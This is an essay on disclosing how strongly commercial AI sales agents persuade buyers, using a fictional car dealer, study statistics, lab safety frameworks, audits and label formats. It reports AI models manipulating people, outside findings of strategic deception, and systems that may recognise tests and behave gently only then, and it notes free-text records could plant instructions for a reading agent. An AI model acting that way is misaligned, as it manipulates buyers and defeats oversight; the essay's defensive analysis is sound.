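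Under the second part of the British test, a doctor who knows what matters to a particular patient must tell her more because of it. The dealer's system knew the buyer needed a car by Monday, but used that knowledge to hold out for a higher price. A similar rule for sales would require the dealer to tell her that her deadline was affecting the price, which would be a profile disclosure.

Surgery is also rare and serious, so a long conversation beforehand is worth the time. People may deal with commercial chatbots several times a week, and nobody would sit through a consent interview to return a pair of shoes. The medical model suits large decisions that are hard to reverse, such as taking out a mortgage or buying a house, and a used car is perhaps near the lower limit.

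Finally, a patient can ask questions. In Shinal v. Toms, Pennsylvania's highest court held that informed consent requires direct communication between doctor and patient. The Hospitalist quotes the court's description of "a back-and-forth, face-to-face exchange", and *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* explains that the surgeon can't leave the explanation to a subordinate. A chatbot might seem better suited to this than a busy surgeon, because it can answer questions at any hour and doesn't have to hurry to the next patient.

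But Johnson did ask, and Kokemoor answered "dozens". She could at least question him under oath later and compare his answer with his operating record. A chatbot may have no information about its own results, or may have instructions to change the subject. If the car buyer asks the dealer's system how much extra people pay when they bargain with it, she can rely on the answer only if it is a figure that someone outside the dealership has checked.

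## Measuring, wording and checking a capability disclosure

A disclosure that gave the car buyer checked answers could fit on one screen. This draft is only an illustration, with fictional names and figures:

| Field | What the buyer reads |
|---|---|
| Goal and paymaster | "This AI works for Harbour Motors. Its instructions are to get the highest price you will accept and to close the sale today. Harbour Motors also earns a commission if you take out a loan." |
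| Data held | "It has your 11 visits to this listing, your postcode and everything you type here." |
| Traits inferred | "It estimates that you need a car by Monday. Without that estimate, its current offer would be about €300 lower." |
| Measured effect on buyers | "In a randomised test, buyers paid this AI €400 more than they paid our staff for similar cars (95% interval: €150 to €650)." |
| Date and tester | "Northgate Audit tested version 3.2 from March to May 2026. You are talking to version 3.4." |

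The dealer holds the instructions and any contracts with lenders, so an inspector can compare the stated goal and paymaster with those documents. The instructions don't reveal goals that come from training, so the software company should have to vouch for this field too. An accurate statement of the goal can also mislead by omission. If the dealer makes €200 on the car and €600 on the loan, a buyer who has read only "get the highest price" will watch the car's price and sign the loan without checking its terms.

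The data may be in several places, such as the dealer's customer database, the software company's chat logs and the files of any firm that sells data to the dealer. An inspector could use test accounts, like those for checking New York's pricing notices, to find out which details the system uses. A bland description is the most likely way to mislead here, because "your postcode" sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know that a seller can use it to estimate her income.

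Inferred traits are the hardest field to fill in. To measure how much an inference changed the price, the dealer would have to rerun the negotiation without the remark that prompted it, while the buyer waited, and do so again whenever she revealed something new. The rule should require dealers to disclose the inference that changed the price most, because they would otherwise pick a trivial one. Even then, a statement such as "It estimates that you need a car by Monday" may sound like a threat, and a buyer who feels found out may give in sooner.

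Nobody knows the size of the effect until someone tests for it. The dealer could commission five tests and publish only the lowest figure, or keep hiring a tester who never finds much. Dealers could not hide the other four results if they had to register each test with a regulator before it started. The regulator could also choose the tester, so that testers could not win business by being lenient.

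### Calculating an effect

A Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India gives the counts needed to work out a persuasion effect by hand. In its finance test, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked people to divide an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one of the funds without revealing that this was its goal, under instructions not to deceive. Others read cards with one-sided arguments. These are the results for people who had initially put most of the money in the other fund:

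| | Switched funds | Did not switch | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI | 314 | 190 | 62.3% |
| Read the cards | 153 | 282 | 35.2% |

The persuasion effect is 27.1 percentage points, the difference between the two shares. A company that advertised "62% of people changed their minds after talking to our AI" would take credit for many people who would have changed their minds after reading a few cards.

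The standard error of the difference between the two groups' shares is the square root of (0.623 × 0.377 ÷ 504 + 0.352 × 0.648 ÷ 435), or about 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 21 to 33 points.

Akbulut and colleagues report the same result as an odds ratio of 3.05 (95% interval 2.33 to 3.98). The odds of switching were 314 to 190 with the AI and 153 to 282 with the cards. Percentage points are safer in a disclosure because many readers would take "three times the odds", though correct, to mean that people were three times as likely to switch with the AI, when they were only 1.8 times as likely.

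The result can depend as much on the comparison as on the AI. The cards argued for the same fund as the AI, so the 27 points measure the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. In the health test, where people chose between two fictional supplements, 40.7% switched after talking to the AI and 46.3% after reading the cards, a gap that could be due to chance. The cards in that test were written as customer reviews and were unusually convincing, while participants found the AI repetitive and not very knowledgeable. A company that wanted to report a small effect could choose a persuasive comparison, so a regulator should prescribe the comparison.

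People in India also responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A car dealer in Lyon therefore can't assume that a figure from a test on American investors applies to its own customers.

For the dealer, the outcome is how far the sale price is above the guide price for a car of that age and mileage. Suppose the tester randomly assigns visitors to the AI or to staff, and 280 people in each group buy. If they pay on average €650 above the guide price with the AI and €250 above it with staff, the effect is €400. If individual results have a standard deviation of €1,500, the 95% interval is about €250 either way, which gives the €150 to €650 in the draft.

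A dealer who sells 40 cars a month through the chat window would need 14 months to collect those 560 sales. A software company with 100 such dealers could collect them in less than a week. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many sales.

Even with random assignment, the price comparison can mislead because it includes only people who bought. If the AI refuses low offers, bargain hunters will leave, and the remaining buyers will have paid more partly because they are the sort of people who pay more. The tester should therefore publish the share of visitors in each group who bought a car. If the AI sold to 28% and the staff to 40%, some of the €400 may be due to differences in who bought.

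A count of manipulative passages in the transcripts measures the AI's behavior and is a poor guide to its effect on people, although having software produce one would be cheaper. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy test, the AI used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when not, yet the two versions persuaded people about equally well. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less persuasive.

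### Why a figure for the model is not enough

Printing a figure that the model's developer had already published would not work, though the dealer would find it easiest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) show why in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue about British politics with 76,977 people, then compared these people's opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

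Two of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. They were apparently the same size but differed in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The older version moved people by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale and the newer one by 11.8. In a direct comparison the gap was 3.5 points, more than twice what the researchers would expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power. A disclosure that named only "GPT-4o" would not have shown this difference.

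The deployer's instructions matter too. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies from persuasion research, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. A dealer could therefore change the system's effect considerably by rewriting one paragraph of its instructions.

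A deployer can also make a model more persuasive by adding software around it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked one to send. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The same method added less than a point on average to the leading companies' models. If the small model's developer had published the figure of 6 points, it would have been accurate for the model alone but too low for the finished product.

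The tester therefore has to examine the whole agent, including its instructions, its access to customer data and any software that selects its replies. To keep the cost down, the software company could test three standard sets of instructions and let dealers print the figure for the set they use. A dealer who wanted to write new instructions would have to pay for a new test.

A measure of accuracy would improve the draft. In the British experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This trade-off may have eased since, because 95.7% of the 2026 campaign chatbot's claims were accurate under similar instructions. A buyer would still want to know whether a system that persuades her to buy a car is accurate about the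 car's service history.

An effect measured straight after a conversation may fade. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This fading matters for a campaign whose election is weeks away, but it doesn't protect a buyer who signs today.

### What the leading laboratories measure

Some AI companies already test for manipulation, mainly to find out whether a model could cause severe harm on a large scale. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, likely resulting in severe harm. The framework calls this threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

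The company has published one test against this threshold in some detail. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people took part, and Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was far below the level that would trigger an alert. A study of that size could have missed a modest difference between the two models.

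*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes an Anthropic test that is further from a sales conversation. In the test, which Anthropic introduced with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, models try to run influence operations on simulated social media, such as a campaign to discourage voting. A version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with reduced safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score close to the maximum and the targets were simulated people.

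xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. OpenAI has gone the other way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three kinds of severe risk, and persuasion is no longer one of them. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called this a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. An AI safety researcher outside the company thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

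The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and the ability to improve AI. One of them, Terra, was the campaign chatbot that moved British adults by 12.6 points.

None of these results could be used to fill in the dealer's form. A model can be far below a threshold for severe harm and still get an extra €400 out of every buyer, and "did not reach our manipulation threshold" would probably reassure the buyer more than it should. The companies also assess their own models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Under the framework, the company aims to inform governments, rather than customers, if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

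Google DeepMind's methods may be more useful than its results. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company was releasing all the materials needed to repeat its studies with human participants. An independent tester could adapt them to car sales, although King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### Updates, and systems that recognise a test

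In the draft, Northgate Audit tested version 3.2, but the buyer is talking to version 3.4. She can't tell whether the mismatch is harmless or makes the €400 figure worthless. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment of an updated model only if the model has become materially more capable and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. That rule is sensible for severe risks, but a gap like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would probably not trigger a new assessment.

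The disclosed figure could instead expire whenever the company changed the model, the standard instructions or the software that selects replies. The notice would then read "Nobody has tested this version. Buyers paid the previous version €400 more." If the company made such changes often, most buyers would see this notice rather than a current figure.

Continuous measurement would work better for a large provider. Suppose its 100 dealers sell 4,000 cars a month through the system, and they permanently send enough randomly chosen visitors to staff to produce 200 of those sales. If prices vary as much as before, each month's figure would be accurate to within about €210. A sudden jump after an update would show up in weeks.

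This would also help with systems that behave differently when they suspect a test. Google DeepMind tracks "situational awareness", a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its setting, because a model that also had enough stealth might escape oversight. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Newer models are presumably better at them. The company also reported that outside evaluators had found a substantial tendency to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances.

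A tester who poses as a buyer is easy to recognise if he has no browsing history and opens every negotiation with the same offer. The system might then bargain gently with him, either because its training somehow taught it to or because the dealer told it to. A dealer could arrange this without advanced AI. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

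Continuous measurement takes its figure from real sales, so there is no separate test for the AI to recognise. Inspectors could still use disguised testers to examine conversations, and compare the results with the sales records. If the AI charged testers €100 more than staff do but charged other customers €500 more, the discrepancy would need to be explained.

Simulated buyers are the cheapest alternative, but they are not a safe substitute for real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues had AI models play the human participants, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies under the explicit instructions and 22.3% under the others, more than twice the rates with real people. Automated reviewers have limits too. The AI that labelled these tactics was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human reviewers only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones.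 An inspector could use it to find suspicious conversations but should not fine anyone based on its labels alone.

### Whether companies would disclose without a law

According to a well-known argument, good performers will disclose voluntarily and so force everyone else to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it in 1981. Suppose that five dealers have verified reliability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers assume that a silent dealer is average, a 3. The dealers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing their scores. Buyers then know that a silent dealer has a 1, 2 or 3, so they expect a 2. The dealer with a 3 now gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the dealer with a 2 also publishes. Only the worst dealer stays silent, and buyers can infer that its score is 1.

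The argument requires disclosure to be cheap and truthful, and buyers to know that the dealer has a score to publish. Buyers must also assume the worst of a dealer who doesn't publish, and many people don't assume this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted these reactions correctly on average, so they had good reason to expect withholding bad news to benefit them.

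The car buyer will get little such feedback. A column on voluntary disclosure on the economics website VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator could do this by requiring an empty field to read "This dealer has chosen not to publish its results."

Dealers would disclose in the opposite order if strength alarmed customers. A reliable car attracts buyers, but a strong bargaining system puts them off, so the dealer with the weakest system would publish first. "Buyers pay our AI only €50 more" would put pressure on the dealer at €100 to publish too, and so on, until only the dealer with the strongest system was silent. In theory, the buyer would again learn everything, because she could infer the reason for that silence. But if she underestimates the system of a dealer who doesn't publish, the dealer with the strongest system benefits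 most.

A dealer must also accept lower earnings per car to have something attractive to disclose. Suppose a gentle system earns the dealer €1,000 per car and a strong one €1,400. At 100 sales a year, the strong system earns €140,000, so switching to the gentle one pays only if disclosure brings in more than 40 extra buyers. Some dealers might manage that in a town with plenty of competition, but a dealer with no rival nearby would keep the strong system and disclose nothing.

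The software company has the opposite interest, because its customers are the dealers. It may advertise "€400 more per car" in its brochure while calling the software "your friendly car-buying assistant" in the chat window. An inspector should start with the brochure. A rule could require companies to give buyers any performance figure they use to market the software to dealers. Following it would cost almost nothing, and a company that wanted to understate the effect to buyers would have to understate it to dealers too.

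Strength is a selling point for an agent that works for the buyer, so its provider may exaggerate what it can do. A firm may also exaggerate its agent's strength to frighten rival bidders out of an auction. An audit therefore needs to catch figures that are too high as well as too low.

### Audits and penalties

Suppose the dealer prints €100 instead of €400, which keeps 30 buyers a year who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. At €1,400 each, the lie is worth €42,000. If auditors catch it one time in ten, the fine has to exceed €420,000 before honesty pays on average, and a small dealership would go bankrupt long before paying that. If they catch it half the time, the fine only has to exceed €84,000. Frequent audits with moderate fines therefore make more sense for small firms than rare audits with very large ones.

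Auditors should not punish honest uncertainty. With an interval of €250 either way, nobody can prove that a dealer who printed €300 should have printed €400. It is much easier to prove that a dealer deleted conversations, hid a test or gave the auditor a false copy of the instructions, so these should carry the largest fines. The dealer would have to keep the conversations and sale prices, and the software company would keep a dated log of every change to the model and instructions. The auditor could then check each set of records against the other. The auditor could see trade secrets, such as the dealer's lowest acceptable price, through the private procedure set out by the European Court of Justice.

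### A notice, a grade or a record for software

Few buyers would read all five fields before asking about a hatchback. A short notice could keep the two most useful facts: "This AI works for the dealer. Buyers pay it about €400 more than they pay our staff." It has to appear before the buyer types anything, because she can't take back her remark about Monday. The notice can leave out the interval and the date if she can open the full version and the notice stops showing the figure once it is out of date.

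A graded label, like the A to G scale on European fridges, would make dealers easier to compare. But it isn't obvious whether a strong bargainer should get an A or a G, since its skill helps the buyer only if it works for her. Grades would also look more precise than the data allow. With bands €200 wide, the draft's interval of €150 to €650 would span four grades. A bargaining agent's rank can also depend on its opponent. Finally, scales become outdated as products change, and AI systems change much faster than fridges. So many appliances reached the top of the European energy label that manufacturers were selling fridges rated A+++ until the EU began to reset the scale in 2021.

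The third format is a machine-readable record, which the buyer's own AI agent could check for her. Existing records for agents contain little that would help. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. Under the protocol, an agent's operator publishes an "Agent Card", a small file that lists the agent's name, description, version, web address, provider, login methods and skills. Its "capabilities" section covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send a reply in pieces as it writes. The dealer could list "negotiates vehicle prices" as a skill without disclosing how well the agent negotiates or what it aims to achieve.

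Other schemes deal with identity. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed technical standard, an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a website can verify whose agent it is. An Agent Card can carry a signature too. A signature proves who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed figure can still be false. The buyer could rely on the €400 figure only if the auditor signed it as well as the dealer.

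The Agent2Agent protocol allows extensions, so a regulator could specify one for capability disclosures. Each record could hold much more than a notice, including separate results for buyers in a hurry, the number of visitors who left without buying, and the date the figures expire. The buyer's agent could verify the signatures, look up the same figures for three other dealers, and advise her not to mention her Monday deadline. It also would not start skipping notices after reading many of them. The record should contain only numbers and fixed codes, because a dealer could use free text to plant instructions for the agent reading it.

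However, this protects only people who have their own agent, and only if that agent is competent and acts in their interest. A free shopping agent might earn commission from the dealers it is supposed to check. Some people also wouldn't want to delegate the checking. The short notice should therefore be compulsory for everybody, backed by the signed record for inspectors and buyers who use an agent. A grade can be added later, once testers agree on what it should measure.

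No experiment has compared these formats. Researchers could randomly assign car buyers to receive the short notice, a grade, the full five fields or an agent that reads the record. Before the bargaining starts, they could ask each buyer whom the dealer's system works for and how much more people pay when they bargain with it. The most important comparison would be the prices buyers paid and the number who found a better deal elsewhere.
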